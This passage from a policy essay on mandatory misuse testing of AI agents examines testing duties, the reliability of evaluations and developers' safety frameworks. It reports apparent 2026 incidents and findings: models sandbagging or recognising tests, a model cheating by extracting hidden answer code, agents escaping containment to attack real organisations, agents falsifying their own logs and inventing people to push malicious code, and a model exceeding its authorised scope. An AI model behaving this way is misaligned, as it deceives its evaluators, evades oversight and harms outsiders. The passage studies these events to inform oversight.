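Dividing the tests this way assumes that builders can and will run their share. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 people who build agents at IBM, each from a different product team. Ten had trouble assessing the risks of their agents. Some had no agreed right answers to score against, others couldn't get enough examples from their clients, and general benchmarks didn't match what their agents did. Thirteen said that mature controls didn't exist yet.

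Fifteen described taking limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or seemed outside their own job. One team depended on a tool with a security flaw, but the team that made the tool didn't consider fixing it a priority. If this happens inside one company, it will be harder to avoid when the developer, the agent builder and the deployer are separate companies.

The interviewees mostly prioritized risks to their product's success, such as errors that would drive users away. Misuse often harms strangers instead, so builders will tend to give it low priority. But eleven interviewees also ranked risks by the consequences of breaking the rules, which suggests that a legal duty to test would change what builders work on. Testing can also produce useful results quickly. One interviewee found through testing that an attacker could take over the agent and, through it,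 the whole system it ran on.

These are self-reports from a single company, and the figures count the people who raised a subject, so they don't show how common a problem is among builders in general. Lee and colleagues recruited people who had already worked on such risks, so the average builder may well be less prepared. The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of deployed agents, lists the technical and safety features of many products. It may help a buyer choose between them, but the buyer still has to find out how the agent behaves with the buyer's own data and permissions.

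### Two methods for deployers

A deployer can work out which tests it needs by starting from what its agent can do. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) take this approach in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, which sets out Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework. They define a capability as an action the agent can take by itself with its tools and access, such as making a payment, publishing an official statement or running code. They prefer this to a list of tools because many tools do the same thing and one tool can allow many different actions.

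For each capability, the organisation asks how it could go wrong and what harm would follow. The framework has three kinds of failure: the agent performs badly, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions. Each plausible combination of capability and failure goes into a risk register, along with the controls that should prevent it or limit the damage. For an agent that can grant refunds, one entry might be a caller persuading it to pay for a fault that never happened. The control is a limit on refunds, and testers try to get past it.

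Two changes would make the method better suited to misuse. None of the three failures covers an agent that works perfectly for a dishonest employee, so the register needs a fourth. The deployer should also leave room for risks that its own staff think of, because Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only those that research or real cases support. Their limit keeps the register manageable, but a criminal's newest idea won't be in the literature yet.

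*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings that differ in how much of the danger a deployer can control. In the first, one organisation runs every agent and can test and change all of them, as an insurer might when several agents process a claim. In the second, several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, and none of them can change the whole system alone. In the third, agents interact with unknown parties on the open internet, and the deployer lacks most of the useful controls because someone else has them or no one does.

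A deployer can use this to sort its tests into those it can run alone, those it has to arrange with partners, and those where it can test only its own side. The report is less useful as a list of dangers from misuse, because it concentrates on failures between agents and leaves out cases where someone, such as a fraudster, breaks the agreed rules.

### A telecoms firm's service agent

A hypothetical telecoms firm buys a customer-service agent from a builder, which rents the model from its developer. The agent talks to customers, changes their contracts, grants refunds of up to £20 and moves their numbers to new SIM cards. Anyone who takes over a customer's number also receives the security codes that banks send to it. The payments agent described earlier relied on customers confirming large payments on their own phones, but the bank cannot test whether a telecoms firm would transfer a customer's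 number to someone else.

| Company | What it tests | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | With refusals off, whether the model can pose as a customer, beat identity checks and handle many calls at once; with refusals on, whether they hold | Results, with the scaffold and effort behind them; known ways past the safeguards; notice of changes to the model |
| Agent builder | Whether people can misuse the finished agent with every tool connected; whether the limits hold when someone fools the model | Every action the tools allow; the widest permissions tested; the checks it expects the deployer to make |
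| Telecoms firm | Whether callers or employees can steal an invented customer's number in a copy of its systems; how soon staff notice and reverse it | Attempted and successful misuse, reported to the builder and the developer |

The developer should share known ways around its safeguards confidentially, and only with companies that need them for testing. Reports from deployers matter because the agent builder can compare them, and it may be the only company able to recognise a thief who makes one attempt at each of forty firms.

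Suppose the builder makes 1,000 attempts to steal a phone number, and the agent approves 40 of them. The builder expects the telecoms firm to text the old SIM and wait for the customer to confirm. If that stops 95% of the approved thefts, two of the 1,000 attempts will succeed, and the builder might reasonably call the agent safe enough.

The telecoms firm sends the text except when customers report their phone stolen, because the thief would receive it. Competent fraudsters therefore all say that the phone was stolen. The check then stops none of them, and with 5,000 attempts a year the firm loses 200 numbers instead of the expected ten. The builder didn't know about the exception, and the firm was unaware of how much depended on the text. Neither needed a better test of the model. If the builder had written down that it was relying on the text, the firm could have tested the stolen-phone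 story and required those customers to show identification in a shop.

### Which changes force a retest?

Gardhouse and colleagues observe that an agent's risks often emerge when it enters a new setting or gains new things to act on, and that the Act's obligations may not increase to match. The telecoms firm would probably enter one of the Act's high-risk areas if it let its agent decide who is creditworthy enough to buy a phone in instalments. It probably wouldn't if it let the agent move 10,000 numbers a day instead of 100, even though that change would be far more useful to a thief. A duty to test for misuse therefore needs its own triggers, separate from the Act's high-risk areas.

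| Change | Who retests | What they repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New or updated model | All three, starting with the developer | The developer's full tests, then the builder's and the firm's attempts at misuse |
| New tool | The builder, or the firm if it adds the tool itself | Misuse of the new tool alone and together with the existing ones |
| Wider permissions | Whoever widens them | The attacks that the wider permissions make more profitable |
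| New exception in the firm's own procedures | The telecoms firm | Attacks that use the exception |

A developer can update a hosted model without the builder noticing, so the developer should give notice and keep the old version running until the builder and deployer have finished their tests.

Adding a tool to an agent creates more to test than the tool itself, because two tools can be harmless separately and dangerous together. One of the IBM interviewees, for example, described keeping an agent from combining a confidential sales database with a web search that wasn't approved to receive the data. An agent with six tools has 15 possible pairs, and a seventh tool adds six more.

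Wider permissions can make old test results misleading even if the agent behaves as before. If the refund limit rises from £20 to £500, fraudsters will put much more effort into each attempt. A test in which people tried about as hard as a fraudster would for £20 would then provide little evidence of how well the agent resists fraud.

### Can small deployers do this?

A dental practice with six staff can't build a copy of its systems and hire people to attack it. Khoo and colleagues consider a detailed, customised assessment of every agent unsustainable in the long run, and some teams at IBM struggled to assess their agents. A testing duty that ignored these limits would lead people to fill in forms without thought, or leave agents to large companies.

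Shared test suites would help somewhat. A trade association could maintain a set of invented patients, scripts for dishonest callers and a scoring program, and the practice could run them in an afternoon. But builders could tune their agents to a shared suite, and criminals could study what it leaves out. The suite also wouldn't include the practice's own exceptions, and exceptions of that kind were the whole problem in the telecoms example.

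Certifying agents would spread the cost of testing better. If a thorough set of misuse tests costs £300,000 and 6,000 practices buy the agent, each practice pays £50. The certificate would have to list the model version, the tools, the widest permissions it covers and the checks that the practice must make itself. The practice would then only have to confirm its settings and make those checks. If the practice connected another tool, the certificate would lapse.

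The duty to test should scale with what the agent is permitted to do. An agent that can only offer available appointments needs almost no misuse testing, one that opens patient records needs some, and one that makes payments or issues prescriptions needs a lot. The European Union instead makes some allowance for a provider's size. Smaller providers of high-risk systems may use a simpler form for their technical documentation and scale their quality management to their size, as long as it is still rigorous enough to ensure compliance. It is sensible to reduce paperwork for small providers, but not testing, since an eight-person payments start-up could run an agent that moves more money than a large retailer's.

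If the duty to test depends on an agent's permissions, companies might try to avoid it by dividing one powerful agent into several weak ones. The law would therefore have to add up the permissions of agents that work together.

Some small deployers will still want an agent with wide permissions that nobody has tested in their configuration. They should have to narrow the permissions until someone has tested it. At the dental practice, the agent might prepare each payment and leave the receptionist to send it, which would take her a few minutes a day.

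## How far can the tests be trusted?

A certificate for the dental practice's agent would be only as reliable as the tests behind it. An agent passes a capability test if the testers can't get it to do the harmful task, and fails if they can. A regulator can conclude much more from a fail than from a pass.

Suppose testers examine 1,000 agents. 200 of them could commit invoice fraud for a determined criminal, and the other 800 all pass. Careful testers catch 90% of the dangerous agents, so 820 agents pass, of which 20 (2.4%) are dangerous. Careless testers catch 40%, so 920 pass, of which 120 (13%) are dangerous. The regulator would have put the chance that an agent is dangerous at 20% before any test, so he learns little from a pass given by careless testers. He also can't tell the two kinds of pass apart unless he knows how hard the testers tried.

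A test can also overstate an agent's ability to commit a crime, if the test task was easier than the real crime or the agent found a shortcut that exists only in the test.

### Passes that come from weak testing

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can establish a lower limit on a model's abilities but never an upper one, because testers can't know that they have found everything the model can do. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory flaw) in a benchmark. When a later project gave the same model a better scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A regulator using Tally's threshold of one in ten would have cleared the model on the first result.

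Government AI institutes from several countries ran a joint exercise to learn which details of an agent test change its outcome. The exercise dates from July 2025, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), so the models are old, but it was mainly about method. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the part on hacking. Testers gave two open-source models two sets of puzzles, ran each task ten times with up to 2.5 million tokens per run, and then varied the settings.

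Making the output more random lowered one model's accuracy but hardly changed the other's. Changing a single tool or prompt made no significant difference. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, because one model stopped early and the other kept going without making progress. But UK AISI warns that a low limit could hide the abilities of a stronger model. It advises testers to try several limits on a comparable model first, then choose one above the point where more tokens stop helping. A law should require developers to provide evidence from such trials instead of fixing a number of tokens, which would soon be too low.

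The testers also found faults in the simulated machines. The models ran into these faults on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, although the tasks could still be solved another way. If an agent solves 50 tasks out of 100 and runs into such a fault in 40% of its failures, its score on working machines could be between 50% and 70%.

Singapore's institute led the other part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of private information. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that when a user asked for something malicious, an agent passed only if it refused outright. An agent also failed if it refused an honest request because a file contained planted instructions, or if it couldn't operate the tools on an ambiguous task. The pass rate of about 40% in English therefore doesn't distinguish agents that were too obliging from those that were too cautious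 or incompetent, so a regulator could not use it to estimate how often the agents would refuse to help a fraudster.

Two language models judged the runs, and people checked their verdicts. The judges disagreed with the people in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. If every disagreement at the 23% rate were a harmful run that the judge marked as safe, an agent that failed 60% of tasks according to people would appear to fail only 37%. Mandatory testing would produce far more transcripts than people can read, so developers will want to use such judges. They should have to publish how often people disagreed with the judge on a random sample, and whether the judge was too lenient or too strict.

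### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, so a dangerous agent can pass. Suppose a model can complete a fraud in 12% of runs, but recognises 30% of its tests and fails those on purpose. Testers will measure a rate of 8.4%, which is below a 10% threshold. If the model recognises half of its tests, a true rate of 19% will be measured as 9.5% and also pass.

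How often this happens is hard to establish. A model may write that it may be in a test and then behave as usual, or it may change its behaviour without any such remark, so counting these remarks gives only a rough rate. METR (2026) reported "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the test environment in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a reason to treat its results with caution, but it doesn't show that the model held back.

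Testers can train a model on the harmful task, which makes it harder for the model to hold back. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work where people can supply examples of success, such as known software flaws. Such training can't bring out an ability that no human has, because nobody can write the examples. This gap is narrower for misuse than for unsanctioned behaviour, because a criminal can use only what he manages to get out of the model. Testers therefore need only get more out of it than he would.

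Propensity results are harder to trust than capability results. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's bad habits, which included cheating and concealing misbehaviour, were obvious enough for OpenAI to detect and report. If later models showed far fewer bad habits, METR would worry that the models had learned to avoid detection. A regulator would therefore need to know how a developer achieved a clean record before giving it much weight.

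### One model, three scores

METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. Cheating means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depends almost entirely on how one counts such attempts.

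| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

If a law required stronger safeguards for every model with a horizon above 24 hours, Sol would be exempt under METR's usual rule but covered under either of the others. The choice of rule also affects how models rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Even if the law specified METR's rule, legislators would not know whether it covered Sol, because the first interval runs from 5 to 40 hours.

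The usual rule of counting cheats as failures also gives a model a lower score the more it cheats, so a developer who left the habit in place could stay under the threshold. Counting cheats as successes overstates the model's ability, since the leaked answer won't be there when a criminal uses the model for real work, although finding it may itself take hacking skill. Barnett and Thiergart write that completing a task proves an ability conclusively, but that is true only after testers have ruled out shortcuts.

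The best remedy is to repair the tasks and run them again. Until then, a law could require developers to report the score under each scoring rule and apply the safeguards if any score crosses the threshold. Some harmless models would be put under safeguards they don't need, but developers would have a reason to pay for the repairs.

METR considered none of the three numbers robust. Its conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of other models rests partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared with it. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

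Broken tasks can make a threshold impossible to reach. ExploitGym is a set of 898 hacking tasks, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of them. If all 198 are impossible, the highest achievable score is 78%, and a rule that applied only above 80% would never take effect. Conversely, if every new model completes a benchmark, a rule based on it applies every time, as would soon happen with the simulated networks.

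### What a rule based on tests takes for granted

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists ten assumptions that developers make when they use tests to argue that a model is safe. Three concern the current model and seven concern forecasts about the next one. Some matter more for misuse than others.

| Assumption | Can a developer justify it for misuse? |
|---|---|
| Testers have considered every route to harm that a misuser could find | Perhaps, with enough outside experts; hardest where the misuser is a state |
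| An agent that fails the test task would also fail at the real harm | Perhaps, if testers understand the crime as well as criminals do |
| Testers bring out at least as much ability as a misuser could | Perhaps, if they have access to the model that he lacks |
| Lesser abilities appear before the dangerous ones and give warning | Not at present |
| The warning comes early enough for a scheduled test to catch it | Not at present |
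| Forecasts based on test results are accurate | Not until forecasters have a track record |

The second assumption fails whenever there is another way to do the harm. In the invoice fraud, testing whether an agent can persuade the clerk is useful only if the money has to go through a clerk. If the agent can get into the supplier's mailbox and change the bank details on a genuine invoice, it may never need to persuade anyone, so a poor score on the test doesn't show that it can't commit the fraud.

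The third assumption can hold for a hosted model, because a misuser lacks the developer's access to it. It fails for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can do everything the testers did and has years to try methods nobody knew at the time of the test. It also fails if someone steals the weights. In their companion paper, Barnett and Thiergart consider it extremely likely that the tests of 2024 missed important threats or failed to bring out models' full abilities.

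They would have regulators require each developer to publish and justify each of its assumptions, leaving out details that would help criminals, and have independent experts review them. Development, and some kinds of deployment, should stop if the tests reveal unacceptable danger or if the developer fails to list its assumptions or justify them adequately. The companion paper adds that outside auditors should get the same access to the model as the developer's own staff, and that thresholds should be much lower than they would be if tests were reliable.

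The requirement to declare assumptions is useful and easy to meet. In the telecoms example, the builder would have had to disclose that it was relying on a text to the customer's old SIM. Requiring development to stop is a much bigger step. According to Barnett and Thiergart, nobody can yet justify several of the assumptions, so the rule would stop most work on advanced models at once. A legislator who wants tests for mass fraud will not accept that, though Barnett and Thiergart may well, since their main concern is catastrophe.

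A milder rule, like the one suggested earlier for biological and chemical weapons, would require a developer that can't justify an assumption to apply the safeguards that failing the test would have required. This would keep most of the benefit, but it works only where suitable safeguards exist, so a downloadable model that can't be recalled might still have to go unreleased.

### When agents under test attacked real organisations

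In 2026, several developers and testers disclosed that their agents had attacked outsiders during tests. This behaviour was unsanctioned, so it is not evidence of how often people misuse agents. It is relevant here because a duty to test would lead to many more such tests.

The OpenAI case became public first. During training runs in May and June, agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI made repairs and restarted its cybersecurity tests, but the agents got out again, and from 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform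 for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed it the next day.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have wanted to learn how the test was scored, mostly because they were stuck on impossible tasks. They thought the scoring program would check how they had obtained each answer. It didn't, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

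Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. All the changes they saw were small, but anyone who relies on an agent's own log to judge a test should keep a second record that the agent can't access. The investigation left out the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's planned remedies, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers also had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to unreliable AI agents.

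OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, the company's models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The six runs, the earliest of which dated from April, affected three organisations in total. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

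The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation, and published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. A newer internal model stopped. Anthropic rightly warns against reading much into three isolated cases. They do show that evaluation awareness can cause problems outside tests as well as in them, because a model that mistakes the real world for a test may do things it would otherwise avoid.

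On 4 August, UK AISI disclosed an incident of its own. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one hacking challenge with several models. In ten of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. A second testing firm reported further cases the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

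The Google case mentioned at the start, in which a Gemini model got into three companies' systems by guessing, followed in September. The same month, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had attacked shared software, also without being asked, but those attacks were simulated and put no outsider at risk.

Most of these facts come from the organisations that ran the tests. Anthropic and UK AISI both planned to have METR review their cases. METR has since called for independent investigations into questions such as whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address its cause. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but that narrower ones could provide the basic facts sooner.

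### Rules for running dangerous tests

Anthropic's six incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of about one in 23,500, while UK AISI's ten in 122 is about one in twelve. If a new law led to 50,000 further runs, Anthropic's rate would produce about two incidents and UK AISI's about 4,100. These aren't forecasts, because Anthropic's figure covers many different tests and UK AISI's covers a single hard one with internet access. But the gap suggests that the number of incidents will depend much more on how companies set up their tests than on how many they run.

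A law that obliges companies to test should therefore also regulate the set-up:

- The tester justifies any internet access for each test, and someone checks the connection before the first run.
- Somebody monitors the runs as they happen and has the authority to stop them.
- The tester confirms that each task can be solved, and the agent can report that it is stuck without losing by it.
- The instructions state which systems the agent may attack, but containment doesn't depend on the agent obeying them.
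- The tester keeps complete records, reviews them afterwards and promptly tells anyone whose systems the agent reached.

The incidents support each of these. Anthropic and Irregular both misunderstood whether the internet was off, so their contract should name the company that has to check. OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alerts are false. During the attack, 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

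Impossible tasks explain only part of the rule-breaking. In some of UK AISI's runs, a faulty prompt made the agent believe it could not succeed within the rules, but agents also broke the rules when they had everything they needed.

Containment makes it harder to elicit what an agent can do. UK AISI had allowed internet access because a real attacker has it, and an agent that can't download a tool may fail for that reason alone. The institute is now building controls that let through only what a test needs. The joint exercise went further and simulated every tool, which made the tests somewhat less realistic but kept the agents away from real people. Where testers have to give up realism, regulators should lower the threshold, because the agent would probably do better outside the test.

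The danger also comes mainly from tests of a bare model's hacking skills. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did. A telecoms firm that tests a finished service agent with its safeguards on therefore takes a much smaller risk than a developer that tests a bare model for hacking skills.

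The law could let any company run the first kind of test but allow the second only at facilities that an inspector has approved. A small developer without an approved facility would have to rent time at someone else's, as it would for tests on a simulated power grid.

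## Are developers' own frameworks enough?

Developers run most tests of the strongest models because they have promised to in safety frameworks that they write, publish and amend themselves. A framework links a capability that the company tracks to a threshold, a test of whether a model has reached it, and a response if it has.

The hacking rules in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* are specific enough to follow from beginning to end. Meta tracks whether a model could make it much cheaper or easier to carry out a cyberattack that kills many people or causes significant financial loss. Testers begin with simple puzzles and give the model ten attempts at each. If it solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates the risk as high and holds back the release until testers have tried the model on realistic networks. Meta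 confirms the high rating if the model breaks into one of these networks from start to finish within ten attempts, without triggering an alert. Meta can then release the model only after showing that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate.

The puzzle stage is sensitive because it allows ten attempts. A model with only a 13% chance of solving each puzzle on a single attempt would reach 75% over ten, if its attempts are independent. The network stage is more likely to miss a dangerous model. Many companies have nobody watching for alarms at night, so a model that sets them off could still rob those companies, but that wouldn't count as a success in Meta's example.

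### What the companies track

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies. Anthropic, Google and Meta have since revised theirs, and OpenAI has announced a rewrite. In the table, the rows for Microsoft and Amazon follow METR's comparison, and Anthropic's row uses the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

| Framework | What it tracks | Who tests and decides | What follows a crossing |
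|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Anthropic tests; its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide | Planned safeguards for each threshold; a promise to delay only in certain situations |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biology and chemistry; cyber; AI self-improvement | OpenAI tests; an internal advisory group may review the decision | "High": safeguards before release. "Critical": safeguards during development too |
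| Google, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; manipulation; AI research and loss of human control | Google tests; an unnamed "governance function" decides | Safeguards and a risk review before outside release, with a safety case at the higher thresholds |
| Meta, April 2026 | Chemistry and biology; cyber, including scams; loss of control | Meta tests; its Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk decides | "High": no release until safeguards work. "Critical": no further development unless the risk is acceptable |
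| Microsoft | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; advanced autonomy, including AI research | Microsoft | A rating from low to critical guides safeguards and release |
| Amazon | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; automated AI research | Amazon | The development team adds "appropriate safeguards" |

Of the twelve frameworks METR compared, eleven covered biological or chemical weapons and eleven covered some form of hacking, but only six covered automated AI research. Only Google and the chipmaker NVIDIA listed manipulation. Nine frameworks had conditions for stopping a release, and eight had conditions for stopping development. Seven included a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities in tests. Under some of the others, a model could pass because testers didn't try hard enough to find out what it could do.

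METR's entries can also go out of date quickly. It listed cyber operations among the dangers Anthropic covered, but Anthropic's July policy has no threshold for them. Anthropic still tests its models' hacking skills, but under this policy no result triggers a set response, even though its Mythos Preview model completed UK AISI's hacking test on a simulated company network in April.

### Why scams and surveillance rarely appear

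METR's summary has no separate entry for financial crime, scams or surveillance for any of the twelve companies. The frameworks are about catastrophes, and most of these crimes hurt one person or firm at a time. If an agent helps a woman's violent former partner find where she is hiding, she may be killed, but no framework in the table would count that as a catastrophe.

But the focus on catastrophe doesn't fully explain the gap. Meta includes a risk only if it is plausible, catastrophic, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These are nearly OpenAI's criteria, but Meta tracks scams and OpenAI does not. Meta's third cyber threat is fraud, extortion and scams on a scale that makes the combined losses severe. It covers the whole crime, from choosing and grooming victims to moving the money. The abilities Meta lists as making it possible include laundering money through chains of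 accounts and running tens of thousands of realistic accounts that pass verification. A company can therefore focus on catastrophe and still test for fraud, provided it adds up the small losses.

Meta publishes a pass mark for hacking but is vague about how it will test for scams. It promises to find out which steps hold criminals back, design a test for each, and set thresholds. Until it publishes those thresholds, nobody outside the company can tell what a model would have to do to cross one.

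### From test to release: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance.

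Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model before release. Acting on "cannot rule out" is the right rule when a weak test result may only mean that the testers fell short. It also let OpenAI add safeguards while the model was still in development. A test just before release would have come too late for that.

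On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, the highest rating in its framework. Two days later it began giving the model to selected organisations, with wider access to follow. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limits the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The rating therefore led to a restricted release rather than a ban. This is consistent with the framework, which allows release if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. But OpenAI itself judged whether they did, and although UK AISI and Irregular both tested Astra, neither could have stopped the release.

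OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Reuters, reported in September that the company had shelved the model because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

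OpenAI gave a model with dangerous hacking skills a restricted release but withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which overstepped its authority. The difference makes sense because limits on access can keep a capable model away from criminals, but they do little about a model that exceeds its authority while working for an honest user. The decision to withhold Astra is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would handle a model whose only fault was its usefulness to criminals.

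### Why leave the list to developers?

Developers know their models best, have them months before anyone else, and can change a test as soon as it stops working. Anthropic amended its policy four times between April and July 2026. One amendment changed the threshold for novel weapons to match the danger better. Two changed the definition of automated research, which Anthropic admits has been hard to specify. A law that used the February definitions would have been outdated by summer.

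In 2024, Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance. It found that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one, and that fixed tests could miss new dangers. A statute that named its tests would be much slower to amend than a company's policy.

The argument from expertise is good for hacking and biology, where developers employ or hire specialists, but much weaker for crimes that concern a bank or a hospital. A developer's staff are unlikely to know which pattern of payments would alarm a compliance officer, or how a forged prescription gets past a doctor. The frameworks also cover these crimes in the least detail.

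Tests that developers set for themselves also cover only the companies that volunteer. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in a copy from December 2025, lists six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had promised a framework at a 2024 summit in Seoul but had not published one. Zhipu develops GLM-5.2, one of the two open-weight models that UK AISI found to be close behind closed models at hacking. DeepSeek, which develops the other, is not on the list.

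### The pledge to pause

A company that can tighten its framework in a month can loosen it just as quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with plans for itself and separate recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

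Anthropic's reason is that the total danger depends on every developer, and that if the careful ones stop, the careless ones will set the pace while the careful ones lose their influence and their ability to do safety research. Anthropic now promises to delay a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable one. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one can show it has contained the danger, and Anthropic's own safeguards fall short of theirs.

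Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by whether they can automate AI research. Neither promise would cover a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon but couldn't automate AI research. Anthropic plans to maintain its existing safeguards against that danger, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. But it does not specify what risk of misuse would make it stop.

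Other companies also allow themselves to take their rivals' behavior into account. Google may treat a release as acceptable partly because a similarly capable public model has weaker safeguards. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. These allowances partly undo one of the frameworks' best features, their fixed baselines for uplift. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline for novel weapons, and Google uses a world without generative AI. But if a company can relax its response because rivals have relaxed theirs, a model may cross a danger threshold and the company may still do little about it.

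Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally is reasonable, but it also counts against relying on voluntary frameworks. Anthropic itself thinks its recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and judged whether their safety arguments were adequate.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies sometimes pause training even when doing so is expensive. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It restarted that run on 28 August. The stricter security caused significant costs and delays, and the new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.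 Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said staff could not resume their work until it met the new requirements, for "as long as it takes to get there", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

On 20 September an OpenAI model in training got past its network restrictions and reached the internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's November account. OpenAI has since built a control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

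These pauses are evidence that a company will sometimes give up time in a race, but they are weaker evidence that frameworks work. The August pause followed both the break-in at Hugging Face and the warning about Astra, so it is unclear how much the threshold alone would have achieved. The September stop followed an escape. OpenAI decided how long each pause lasted and when its new safeguards were good enough. Its framework also has no threshold for invoice fraud, so a company whose agents became excellent at only that would have had neither a
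 threshold nor a break-in to respond to.

OpenAI is also rewriting its framework just as its models approach or cross the framework's thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The new version may well be stricter, since OpenAI has tightened its other rules, but OpenAI doesn't need outside approval for the new thresholds.

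### Can anyone hold companies to their word?

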